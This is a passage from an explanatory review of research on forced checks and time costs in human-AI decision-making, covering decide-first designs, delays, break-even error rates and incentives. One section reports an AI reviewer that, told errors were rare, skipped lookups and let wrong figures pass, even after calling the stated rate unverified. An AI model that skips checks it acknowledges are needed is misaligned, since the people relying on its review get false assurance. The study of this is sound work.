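| Second | No | No AI | 0.66 | 86 | – |
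| Second | No | Advice-first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| Second | No | Decide-first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Second | Yes | No AI | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| Second | Yes | Advice-first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Second | Yes | Decide-first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Decide-first scored one to three points higher in all four comparisons, but none of these differences was significant. The added time varied much more. Without timers, deciding first added 17 seconds per alien in the first experiment and only three in the second.

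The untimed shifts in the first experiment were probably not very relaxed. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had already worked a timed shift kept up their pace without timers, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which nobody switched between timed and untimed shifts.

In the second experiment, people without timers took well over a minute per alien in every design. They probably worked through the rules whether or not the AI's answer was on the screen, so deciding before seeing the advice added little more than the time needed to look at it.

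With timers, however, decide-first was significantly slower than advice-first and led to significantly less overreliance. People with advice-first cut their time by 35 seconds per alien, and their overreliance rose from 41% to 59%. People with decide-first cut theirs by 24 seconds, and their overreliance rose only from 36% to 44%. It seems that people in a hurry save time by relying on the AI, and that a forcing step takes away part of this saving.

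Part of the 14-second gap may come from the timer. After people in the decide-first group gave their first answer, the timer reset to 20 seconds for them to revise it. They could therefore spend up to 80 seconds on an alien without going over the suggested time, while the advice-first group had 60.

Overreliance fell from 59% to 44%, but the average score rose by only 0.02. The gain was limited partly because the AI's advice was flawed for only 40% of aliens, so the drop affected about 6% of all answers. If people had found the best medicine every time they stopped copying flawed advice, they would have gained a full point where the advice was wrong and half a point where it was second-best, raising the average score by about 0.045. They gained less than half of that, perhaps because some chose a different wrong medicine and others rejected good advice, as seems to have happened in the meal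 experiment. The shortfall is also small enough to be due to chance.

### What 20 minutes produce

When more cases are always waiting, people who take longer on each decision make fewer of them. The next table applies the second experiment's averages with timers to a 20-minute shift. For example, advice-first takes 41 seconds per decision, which allows about 29 decisions in 1,200 seconds, and 74% of those are right.

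| Design | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice-first | 29.3 | 21.7 | 7.6 |
| Decide-first | 21.8 | 16.6 | 5.2 |
| Difference | 7.5 fewer | 5.1 fewer | 2.4 fewer |

Decide-first avoids 2.4 errors but loses 5.1 right answers, so it is better only if an error does more than about twice as much harm as a right answer does good (5.1 / 2.4 ≈ 2.1). If treating an alien correctly is worth $10, an error has to cost more than about $21.

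With decide-first, people give about 3.2 right answers for every wrong one. If a wrong answer does more than 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good, even decide-first does more harm than good overall, and it would be better to leave the aliens untreated or find a more careful method. So on these figures, decide-first is the best choice only when a wrong answer does between two and three times as much harm as a right answer does good.

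The result is very different without a deadline. Decide-first takes 79 seconds per alien, which gives 12.0 right answers and 3.2 wrong ones in 20 minutes. Advice-first takes 76 seconds, which gives 12.2 right and 3.6 wrong. Decide-first is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about a third as much harm as a right answer does good, which will be true of most serious decisions.

Many professionals also can't skip cases. A doctor with 20 patients has to see all 20, so a slower design means a longer shift instead of fewer decisions. With timers, decide-first added 14 seconds per case and 0.02 to the score, or 700 seconds (nearly 12 minutes) for each additional right answer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else the doctor could do with the time, which the break-even calculation in the next section covers.

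All these figures are rough because the "right" answers are points, not counts, and a second-best medicine earns half a point. An average score of 0.74 could mean that people chose the best medicine for 74% of aliens and a wrong one for 26%, or the best for 60%, the second-best for 28% and a wrong one for 12%. In the second case, only about 3.5 of the 29 aliens would get a wrong medicine, and the table would exaggerate the number of serious errors. Readers can't tell from the published averages which mix occurred.

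The accuracy difference is also uncertain. Based on the standard errors, decide-first could be from about two points worse than advice-first to six points better. The cost at which decide-first becomes the better choice would then be from about 1.3 to 4 times the value of a right answer. If the true difference is at the lower end, advice-first dominates decide-first. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that advice-first is the better tradeoff under time pressure.

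Dividing 20 minutes by an average time is also an approximation, because faster people get through more aliens and contribute more of the answers.

### Slowing down only some people

Deciding first may help one group much more than it helps the average participant. Swaroop and colleagues split their participants in half by how often they overrelied on the AI. They then looked at a fourth group, whose aliens were randomly presented with no advice, advice-first or decide-first. Among those working with timers, the half who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles with advice-first and 70% with decide-first. On easy puzzles, they scored about the same with both designs but were faster with advice-first. The half who overrelied less gained almost nothing from deciding first, and it usually slowed them down.

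This suggests slowing down only the people who rely too heavily on the AI, and only on hard cases. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis of a small sample, and the researchers don't report a significance test for it. Each AI design with timers had about 46 people, so the half who overrelied more was probably about 23 people. At the average pace, each would have seen three or four hard puzzles with each kind of advice, so the 55% and the 70% are each based on roughly 80 answers.

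These people also scored surprisingly low with advice-first, at 55%. The AI was equally reliable on easy and hard puzzles, so copying all its advice would have given them an average of 70%, the level they reached by deciding first. With advice-first, they must have rejected some good advice as well, or been unlucky with the advice they saw.

To use the finding, a designer would need to know who overrelies. People's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the next ten. Their answers to personality questions, including those on need for cognition, did not significantly predict it. Swaroop and colleagues also report that people who overrelied more answered faster, but they give a correlation of −0.04, which with 138 people can't produce the p-value of 0.0008 printed next to it. They may have printed the slope of a regression line instead of the correlation.

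Outside an experiment, software can't easily measure overreliance because nobody knows which advice is wrong. An employer would have to mix in test cases with known answers or wait for the outcomes of real cases.

Forcing only some decisions may also affect the others. Without timers, people who got a random mix of designs overrelied on the AI significantly more in their advice-first puzzles than people who always got advice first. Following earlier work by Noti and Chen, Swaroop and colleagues call this a scarcity effect, meaning that people rely on advice more when they get it less often. The effect didn't appear with timers, perhaps because people were already relying heavily on the AI. The mix also included puzzles with no advice, so it is unclear whether the forced puzzles contributed to the effect.

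### Would waiting do as much?

A forcing step makes people engage, but it also takes time, during which they might have thought harder anyway. If the time alone produces the benefit, designers could use a simple delay and spare people the questions. The meal experiment tested both a 30-second wait and having people decide first, and found no significant difference between them, but the researchers didn't match the wait to the time that deciding first took.

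In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) note that people had long associated slow technology with reflection, but that nobody had established whether waiting helps people who make judgements with an algorithm. In a series of online experiments, they found that users assessed an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. Barber writes on his website that a word processor should respond quickly, but that speed may be the wrong goal for an algorithm that helps decide whether someone should get parole.

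Knowing an algorithm's accuracy should help people decide how much weight to give it. But it doesn't guarantee better decisions, because someone who knows that the AI is wrong about a quarter of meals still has to identify those meals.

More time can also help after the advice has appeared. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with more time were less anchored to the AI's recommendation and used more of their own knowledge.

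Delay can also change what people think of the AI without changing what they do. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), 240 people did short tasks with a chatbot, such as writing a slogan or improving a reply to a friend. The chatbot used the same model for everyone but took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to start each answer, depending on the group. The 2-second group rated its answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than the 9-second (6.09) and 20-second (6.11) groups did, and as less useful than the 9-second group did.

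The delay didn't significantly affect how often people prompted the chatbot or copied its text, or how they rated their workload. That isn't very surprising, because people sent only five or six prompts each. The 20-second group therefore waited less than two minutes longer in total than the 2-second group, in a session of about 25 minutes.

Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and only five said they had used the time productively, for instance to plan their next question. All five were in the group that waited 9 seconds, and none were in the group that waited 20. This is discouraging for the meal experiment, where the researchers hoped people would use the 30-second wait to form their own guess. A message such as "AI is processing the image" could backfire if it made people think the AI had worked hard on its answer, though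 trust ratings didn't differ between Tan and colleagues' three groups. They didn't score the finished work, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the wait made anyone's decisions better or worse.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that delay can also reduce trust in an algorithm. In their account, people take visible effort as a sign of quality in human predictions because they think prediction is hard for humans, but not in algorithmic predictions, because they think it is easy for algorithms. A chatbot that writes slogans may seem more like a human in this respect than forecasting software does. A delay could therefore make people trust one tool more and another less, regardless of whether the advice is right.

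### An experiment with a time-matched control

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) used a time-matched control group, which waits as long as the forced group but doesn't have to engage. The study's 398 participants wrote a short essay about the four-day working week, based on summaries of four sources.

One group wrote without AI, and a second had an ordinary chatbot from the start. A third group used a design called Engage-to-Unlock, in which the chatbot could coach them but could not write text for them until their draft contained a position and at least one argument for it. Each person in the time-matched group was paired with someone from the Engage-to-Unlock group, and their chatbot was scheduled to start writing text after the same number of minutes as their partner's, whatever they had written by then.

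Afterwards, everyone judged without help eight AI-written passages about the same sources. Four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support. This tested whether the effort people put into the essay helped them catch AI mistakes later. A dash in the table means the paper's text gives no figure.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Time-matched | Engage-to-Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
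| Minutes writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| Minutes judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Total minutes | 43.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 45.4 |
| Share of essay copied word for word from the AI | – | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Flaws found and correctly classified | – | 38% | 45% | 44% |

People with Engage-to-Unlock spent almost five minutes longer on the essay than those with the ordinary chatbot, then almost five minutes less on the passages. Both differences were significant. They judged the passages about as accurately as the others, but saved no time across the two tasks.

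Su and colleagues emphasise that Engage-to-Unlock had the highest accuracy per minute, but their calculation includes only the time people spent on the passages, not the extra time they spent writing. Leaving out the writing time makes sense if people had to write the essay anyway and the extra time improved it, but the researchers didn't grade the essays for quality. They also highlight that people with Engage-to-Unlock correctly classified 90% of the flaws they noticed, compared with 78% for the ordinary chatbot. The published percentages imply that each group noticed only about 49% of the flaws. When the researchers included the missed flaws, the difference was no longer significant.

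The time-matched group did as well as the Engage-to-Unlock group on most measures. They copied about as little from the AI, gave similar effort ratings and correctly diagnosed about as many flaws. The main difference was that the time-matched group took almost three minutes longer to judge the passages, which was significant (p = 0.039). Delaying the AI's writing may therefore account for much of the benefit, while making people engage may have sped up their later checking.

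Both groups could use the coaching chatbot from the beginning and sent it most of their prompts, so the experiment can't show what an idle delay would do.

The control had other problems. Su and colleagues recruited the time-matched group later than the rest, because they first needed the unlocking times, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Of the group's 94 members, 34 never got the unlocked chatbot. Twelve finished before it was due, eight were paired with people who had never unlocked it, and a software fault kept the other 14 from getting it.

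Among the 60 who did get it, 22 had already written a position and an argument, so they had met the engagement requirement voluntarily. Another 16 still had an empty page. The time-matched group therefore included both people who engaged and people who didn't, which could hide part of the benefit of engagement.

The researchers suggest that people who engage early understand the sources better, so they can check the passages faster. If so, people who wrote the whole essay without AI should have been fast too, but they took 21 minutes, over three minutes longer than the Engage-to-Unlock group. Alternatively, people may have had a rough idea of how long the session should last and hurried through the passages if the essay had taken too long. The similar totals fit this idea, but the time-matched group also spent longer on the essay and hurried much less afterwards.

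The forcing step raised effort ratings in this study, unlike in the meal and plan-review studies. People using Engage-to-Unlock rated their effort at 5.15 out of 7, compared with 4.47 for the ordinary chatbot. They didn't report significantly more frustration or time pressure.

### Thinking first with a fixed deadline

Another way to separate engagement from time is to give everyone the same number of minutes and vary when they can use the AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee did this in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), with 393 people playing city council members. In the scenario, a company that had polluted the water offered to address the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining whether to accept the offer.

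Some people could use a chatbot only in the first third of their time, some only in the last third, some throughout and some not at all. Access in the last third is close to decide-first, since people have to start the work themselves. Essays gain a point for each valid argument, each reference to a document and each comment on how trustworthy a source is, and lose points for invented facts, writing errors and repetition.

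| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Gain from the extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With a 10-minute limit, people who got the chatbot late did worst, and significantly worse than those who had it from the start. They had under seven minutes to read seven documents and begin writing on their own, and many said they couldn't use the chatbot effectively once they had it. On average, they added fewer than one argument in the time left.

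With 30 minutes, the order reversed, and people who started alone scored about a point higher than those who had the chatbot from the start. None of the differences between pairs of groups at 30 minutes was significant, but the overall pattern, in which the best time for access depends on the deadline, was (p < 0.001).

Cognitive forcing may not simply trade time for accuracy. In the alien experiment, people could take longer over each case, so deciding first added seconds and left their score about the same. When a single task has a short, fixed deadline, people can't take longer, and deciding first makes their work worse.

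People who started with the chatbot also made poor use of extra time. They gave almost no more arguments beyond the chatbot's in the 30-minute version than in the 10-minute version, while those who started alone gave about two more. This suggests that thinking first has a benefit beyond extra time, because both groups in the longer version had the same 30 minutes.

But people who got the chatbot late scored no better than people who never had it. The chatbot did make their essays more balanced. The gap between the number of arguments for and against the offer was 3.42, compared with 4.41 in the group without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in favour once they could use the chatbot. Zhi and colleagues also found that, after 30 minutes, people without AI remembered more of the documents than people who had it throughout, which would matter to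 a council member who had to defend the decision in a meeting.

The score measures how well people argued, regardless of whether they accepted the offer. Someone who gives six arguments in an essay hasn't necessarily made a better decision than someone who gives four.

Spending longer on each essay also means finishing fewer of them. Someone with half an hour and three such essays to write could use the chatbot early, spend ten minutes on each and score about 11.4 points in total. Someone who spent the whole half-hour on one essay and started without the chatbot would score 5.8. For a city with one large settlement to consider, the single, more thorough essay is probably worth more, but an official with many routine cases might reasonably prefer the three quick ones.

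## When is a forced check worth its minutes?

A forced check is worth the time when the mistakes it prevents would do more harm than the lost time and the new mistakes it causes. If the AI is rarely wrong, or if a mistake is easy to fix later, even a check that catches errors can waste time on average. In the meal experiment, forcing would probably have lowered accuracy if the AI had been wrong on fewer than about a fifth of the meals.

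### Rescued and spoiled decisions

A forcing step helps mainly when the AI is wrong and does harm mainly when the AI is right. Its net gain per decision is therefore

(*q* × *r* − (1 − *q*) × *s*) × *V*

Here *q* is the AI's error rate, *r* is the share of decisions the step corrects when the AI is wrong, and *s* is the share it makes wrong when the AI is right. *V*, the stakes, is how much better a right decision is than a wrong one. The step is worthwhile if this gain exceeds the value of the added minutes, which depends on what else the person could have done with them.

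For the right ingredient in the meal experiment, *r* was about 19% and *s* about 5%, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The table shows the calculation and does the same for two other results that Buçinca and colleagues report: the share of meals where people also chose the best replacement, and the percentage of carbohydrate each swap removed.

| Measure | Change where the AI was wrong | What that is worth over all meals | Actual change over all meals | Implied change where the AI was right |
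|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed | +19 | +4.75 | +1 | −5 |
| Best replacement chosen as well | +6 | +1.5 | −2 | −4.7 |
| Carbohydrate removed | +8.4 | +2.1 | −0.5 | −3.5 |

The last column is a rough estimate, calculated as the actual change minus the expected one, divided by 0.75, the share of meals where the AI was right. Judging by the standard errors, the true overall change in the first row could be more than five points higher or lower, so forcing may not have made people lose any right answers. But on all three measures it seems to have made them lose some, and on two of them the losses slightly outweighed the gains.

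Even ignoring the time it takes, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is inaccurate enough. The gains and losses balance when *q* equals *s* / (*r* + *s*). With these figures, that is 5 / 24, or about 21%, for the right ingredient and about 44% for the stricter measure. Both thresholds assume that people would rescue and spoil the same shares of decisions with a better or worse AI, which is doubtful because they might trust it differently.

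A forced check can be judged by how many minutes it adds for each extra right answer. If the 30-second wait performed like the average of the three forcing designs, 100 meals would take 50 minutes longer and yield one more right ingredient. For most dinners, that isn't worth the time. In the alien experiment, deciding first under time pressure added nearly 12 minutes per extra right answer. A doctor might well accept that if a wrong prescription means a 20-minute repeat visit.

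Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this threshold the break-even defect cost and calculates it for a study of management consultants by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The researchers chose a task because the AI handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got 84.5% right, while those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and got 60% right. A forcing step that returned the second group to the first group's time and accuracy would add 11.5 minutes per task and prevent about one wrong answer for every four given. It would save time overall if a wrong answer took more than about 47 minutes to fix.

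Using a single value for *V* also assumes that a rescued decision and a spoiled one matter equally. In cancer screening, for example, missing a tumour is much worse than ordering an unnecessary scan. If each rescued meal counted five times as much as each spoiled one, the net gain from forcing in the first row would be 20 points, not 1.

### Checking as a search

The shares *r* and *s* have to come from an experiment, and most employers won't run one. Lijo's model instead estimates the benefit of a check from how long it lasts. It borrows from search theory, which Koopman set out for the US Navy in the 1940s. If an AI's draft contains an error that the reader hasn't found yet, each further minute of looking has the same chance of finding it. The chance of having found it after *t* minutes is then

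1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 and *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If *k* is 5 minutes, the reader has an 18% chance of finding the error in the first minute, 45% in three minutes and 86% in ten. The curve flattens because the longer someone has looked, the more likely it is that they have already found the error.

*M* is the number of minutes saved by catching an error now instead of dealing with it later. A check of *t* minutes saves an average of *q* × *M* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)) minutes. Checking is most productive at the start, when it saves *q* × *M* / *k* minutes per minute spent. If that rate is less than one, a check of any length takes more time than it saves. The break-even error rate is therefore *k* / *M*, the average time to find an error divided by the minutes saved by catching it.

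If an error takes 5 minutes to find and catching it saves 100 minutes, the break-even rate is 5%. A forced 3-minute check that catches 45% of errors saves 0.9 minutes per draft if the AI is wrong 2% of the time (0.02 × 0.45 × 100), and 9 minutes if it is wrong 20% of the time. After subtracting the 3 minutes, the check loses 2.1 minutes per draft in the first case and gains 6 in the second.

The 5% threshold applies only to the first instant of checking. A forced step of fixed length needs a higher error rate to save more time than it takes, because checking finds less in the later minutes. The last three columns of this table show the average minutes gained or lost per draft.

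| Length of forced check | Errors found | Lowest error rate at which it pays | AI wrong 2% of the time | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 10% | 5.3% | −0.3 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| 3 minutes | 45% | 6.6% | −2.1 | +1.5 | +6.0 |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 11.6% | −8.3 | −1.4 | +7.3 |

The best length for a check is *k* times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI's error rate to the break-even rate. This is about 3.5 minutes when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 7 minutes when it is wrong 20% of the time. In both cases, 5% of the drafts still go out with an error, because the shorter check misses half of the errors and the longer one misses a quarter. In this model, a better AI saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until the AI's error rate falls below the break-even rate.

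### Stakes, better AI and errors that are hard to find

The break-even error rate falls as the stakes rise. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair now, or 10 hours to deal with later, so checking saves time on average if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. If catching an error saved only 10 minutes, the AI would have to be wrong at least half the time for checking to be worthwhile.

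A forcing step can stop being worthwhile when the AI improves. The 3-minute check in the illustration saves 6 minutes per draft with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time. With an AI that is wrong 2% of the time, the same check loses 2 minutes per draft. If each error wasted ten hours, checking would still be worthwhile after the switch, but the best length would drop from about 16 minutes to 4. Designers should recalculate the length of a forced check whenever the AI changes.

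Requiring people to review every output also limits how much time AI can save. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, an expert takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. Lijo calculates that if experts reviewed every output, GPT-5 could make this work at most 3.6 times faster, even if it never made a mistake.

The break-even rate is higher when errors are harder to find. If the average error in the illustration took 20 minutes to find instead of 5, the rate would rise from 5% to 20%. A 3-minute check would find only 14% of the errors, and with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time it would save 2.8 minutes, slightly less than it takes. Forced checks are less worthwhile when errors are well hidden because people would rarely find them in a few minutes. It would be better to make the errors easier to find, for instance by showing the source next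 to each figure.

*The Checking Problem* (2026) applies similar reasoning to companies in regulated industries. Copying fields out of documents is much slower than checking the copied values, so an AI tool is worth using even if someone reviews every output. When the work depends on judgement, checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so the tool isn't worth using. The paper recommends asking vendors whether the tool can detect its own errors and whether its citations can be traced, instead of how accurate it is.

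Records of past work can give a rough value for *k*. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, used data on a clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases alone and with an AI. By their formulas, the clinician spent 107 seconds per case checking the AI and caught 9% of its errors. On Lijo's curve, the average error would then take about 18 minutes to find. The AI was wrong in 63% of cases, because an answer counted as right only if it matched the experts on all 14 possible findings. Even with that many errors, checking would be worthwhile only if catching one saved more than about 29 minutes. These numbers mainly illustrate the method, because they depend on a difference of one case between the AI alone, which got 14 right, and the clinician with the AI, who got 15.

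### What people would have done anyway

A forced check is most valuable for people who would otherwise not check at all. Suppose the AI in the illustration is wrong 20% of the time, but the user thinks the figure is 2%. Given that belief, the user reasonably skips the check, and loses 8 minutes per draft compared with checking for the best length of time. A forced 3-minute check recovers 6 of those minutes.

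Another user already spends 5 minutes checking and finds 63% of the errors. Adding a forced 3 minutes raises that to 80% and saves 3.3 minutes per draft, barely more than the 3 minutes added. If the AI is wrong only 10% of the time, the added check takes more time than it saves.

Trusting the AI too much tends to waste more time than trusting it too little. If someone thinks the AI is ten times more reliable than it is, Lijo's formula gives a loss of 6.7 times the average time to find an error, or about 34 minutes when that time is 5 minutes. If they think it is ten times less reliable, they lose about 7 minutes. The larger figure applies only when the AI is wrong so often that even the trusting user checks a little. Still, the difference is a reason to make the check slightly too long when the error rate is uncertain.

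Lijo tested how too much trust affects an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs of nine figures each against company filings. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes of work and each missed error as 10 hours. When 30% of the briefs contained an error and the reviewer was told so, it missed none. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. By the values in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of lookups per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A warning that the stated rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of the 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

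In the experiment, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so the error survived only when it didn't look up such a line. Forced checking could fix that kind of failure. When people look at an error and still don't recognise it, making them look for longer may do little. The reviewer was a single AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so the experiment can't show how people would behave.

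### Why a worker and an employer may disagree

So far, the calculation has counted all lost time together, but different people lose it. Suppose catching an error saves 100 minutes, 20 for the worker and 80 for colleagues and customers. The worker's break-even rate is then 5 / 20, or 25%, and the employer's is 5%. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, even a diligent worker who judges it accurately is better off not checking at all, while the employer wants about 7 minutes of checking per draft.

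Huang and colleagues model this conflict in more detail. A worker can do the task alone, hand it to the AI unchecked, or hand it over and check the result. In their illustrative figures, succeeding rather than failing is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer counts only 30% of the worker's effort against that gain.

Suppose a worker gets a task right 75% of the time, using 1 unit of effort, and is too poor at checking the AI's work for checking to be worthwhile. Each success is worth 14 units. If the AI gets the task right 65% of the time, delegating would lose the worker 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 units in success and save 1 unit of effort, so the worker does the task alone. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating loses 0.7 units and still saves 1. The worker therefore switches abruptly to delegating after a small improvement in the AI, and the success rate falls from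 75% to 70%.

A decide-first step could reverse this by making the worker do the task again. On the same figures, the employer would gain 1.3 units from the higher success rate and lose 0.3 for the extra effort, a net gain of 1, while the worker would lose 0.3 overall. The step is therefore worth the time to the employer but not to the worker, who could reasonably resent it. Huang and colleagues also find that tight limits on time or attention push more workers towards unchecked delegation.

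An employer could instead pay people for accurate work, but this gets more expensive as the AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this problem, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a worker wants an extra $1 to do a 3-minute check that finds 45% of errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the chance of a right answer by 9 percentage points, so the bonus for each right answer has to be about $11. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the bonus has to be about $111, and the employer pays it on nearly every task because nearly every answer is right even without a check.

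In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the work avoids this. They propose planting errors in a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for correcting them. If one task in ten has a planted error, a bonus of about $22 gives the same worker enough reason to check and costs the employer about $1 per task on average. This works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones.

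A forcing step reduces the reward for skipping the check, because people who have to spend the 3 minutes anyway save only effort by not checking properly. But an employer can require time more easily than attention, as the writers who padded their prompts showed. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) points out that rewards and performance targets can affect how much people rely on AI, because following its advice takes no effort and thinking independently does. A worker with a quota of drafts has a reason to spend the forced minutes resting or planning the next draft.

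### Where the calculation can go wrong

The break-even calculation needs the AI's error rate, which users rarely know. To be 95% confident that an AI is wrong less than 5% of the time, someone has to check 59 drafts thoroughly and find no errors. For the 0.85% in Lijo's example, it takes 352 drafts. The number is roughly 3 divided by the break-even rate. High stakes lower that rate, so more drafts are needed to justify dropping a check. The results apply only to the kind of task they came from, and a new version of the AI may behave differently.

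The AI's error rate can also vary widely between cases, which an average doesn't show. Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of easy drafts and 41% of hard ones, and one draft in ten is hard. Its average error rate is 5%, and a 3-minute check on every draft loses 0.7 minutes per draft. Checking only the hard drafts gains 1.5 minutes per draft, averaged over all drafts. This assumes software can pick out the hard drafts, which the evidence on targeted checking addresses.

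The calculations also assume that the AI's errors are unrelated to how hard a case is for people. In the meal experiment, the researchers chose which meals the AI would get wrong, and those meals were no harder for people than the others. People without AI found the right ingredient on 49% of them, compared with about 40% of the rest. A real AI would probably fail more often on photographs that people also find confusing. If forcing had corrected half as many of the AI's mistakes and spoiled the same number of right answers, accuracy would have fallen by 1.4 points instead of rising by one.

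Errors may also be related. For example, an AI may misread every invoice from one supplier. The first check that catches this mistake lets the company fix all the later ones, so it is worth far more than the formula predicts. After the fix, further checks on those invoices are worth less.

Attention is unlikely to stay constant either. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which combines a formal model with a field experiment on 181 professional recruiters, argues that people have less reason to stay attentive as AI gets better. People working with a very good AI may therefore get worse results than people working with a weaker one. Lijo also cites research by Wolfe and colleagues, who found that people often miss rare items in visual searches. Suppose the AI in the illustration is wrong 8% of the time. A 3-minute check saves a net 0.6 minutes per draft if people take 5 minutes on average to find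 an error, but loses 0.9 minutes if boredom doubles that average to 10.

The search curve also assumes that people can find errors from the first second of checking, but they usually have to read the draft first. If reading takes the first 2 minutes, a 30-second check finds nothing and a 3-minute check finds 18% of the errors instead of 45%. Huang and colleagues find that when the first bit of checking achieves little, the best amount of checking can jump from none to a lot. A very short forcing step could then be worse than either a full check or no check.

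Finally, Lijo's model leaves out cases where people replace the AI's right answers with wrong ones. Suppose the 3-minute check leads people to do this with 1% of the right answers, and each mistake loses 100 minutes. The lowest AI error rate at which the check saves time then rises from 6.6% to 8.7%. If people replace 5% of the right answers, as the estimate from the meal experiment suggests, it rises to 16%.

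## Which other uses of the same time do more good?

Making the AI's mistakes easier to spot probably does more good than making people look for them longer. Saving the extra time for cases where the AI has low confidence is also promising, but only if its confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong. Most of the evidence is indirect, because researchers have usually compared these alternatives with ordinary AI advice, not with a forcing step that takes the same amount of time.

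### More time where the AI is unsure

When a step interrupts every case, most of the added time goes to cases where the AI is right. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether people do better when they spend more of their time on doubtful cases. Online workers saw facts about a student, such as absences and past failures, on the same screen as an AI's prediction, and predicted whether the student would pass a class.

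The first experiment measured the effect of extra seconds. Each of 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and couldn't move on until the time ran out. The longer blocks were therefore somewhat like the 30-second wait in the meal experiment, except that people could already see the AI's advice. The researchers reversed a correct AI prediction in 8 of the 36 cases. People rejected these wrong predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, however long they had.

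If the AI is wrong in one case out of five, adding 15 seconds to every case takes about 6.6 minutes for each additional wrong prediction that people reject. If software could flag a group of cases in which the AI is wrong half the time, adding 15 seconds only to those would take about 2.6 minutes for each one. Both figures are rough because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each length. The confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points per added second.

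The second experiment tested targeting itself, with 479 people and 40 students to judge. The AI was less than 75% confident about 20 of the students. Two groups had 25 seconds for each of those students and 10 seconds for each of the rest, and one of these groups also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two other groups had the same total time, divided evenly for one and at random for the other.

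| Group | Seconds per student | Right, all cases | Right, AI wrong and unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, time divided evenly | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| AI, time divided at random | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, more time where it was unsure | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with confidence shown | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Moving time to the doubtful cases did almost nothing by itself. People did significantly better on cases where the AI was wrong and unsure only when they could also see its confidence, and even then their overall accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of the other groups with AI. No group saw the AI's confidence with equal time for every case, so the one-word confidence label may have produced the gain without the extra 15 seconds, as Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge.

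The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its mistakes. It was right about 60% of all the students and 70% of those it was confident about, so it must have been right about only half of the rest. The 20 unsure cases therefore contained 10 of its 16 mistakes, while 20 cases picked at random would have contained 8 on average. Targeting helps more when errors are more concentrated, as in the previous section's example of easy and hard drafts, where the hard drafts make up a tenth of the total but contain 82% of the errors.

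People who got more time when the AI was unsure, but weren't told why, also agreed with it less often when it was confident (84%, compared with about 88% in the groups whose time was divided evenly or randomly). Rastogi and colleagues suspect that spending longer on the AI's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was.

### Other ways to direct attention

A disagreement between the person and the AI can also flag a decision for review. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same person, with help from software that was right 92.5% of the time. In one of their three experiments, people decided first and saw the AI's advice only if it contradicted them. They followed both wrong and right advice less often than people who saw the advice from the start, and overall performance didn't differ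 significantly.

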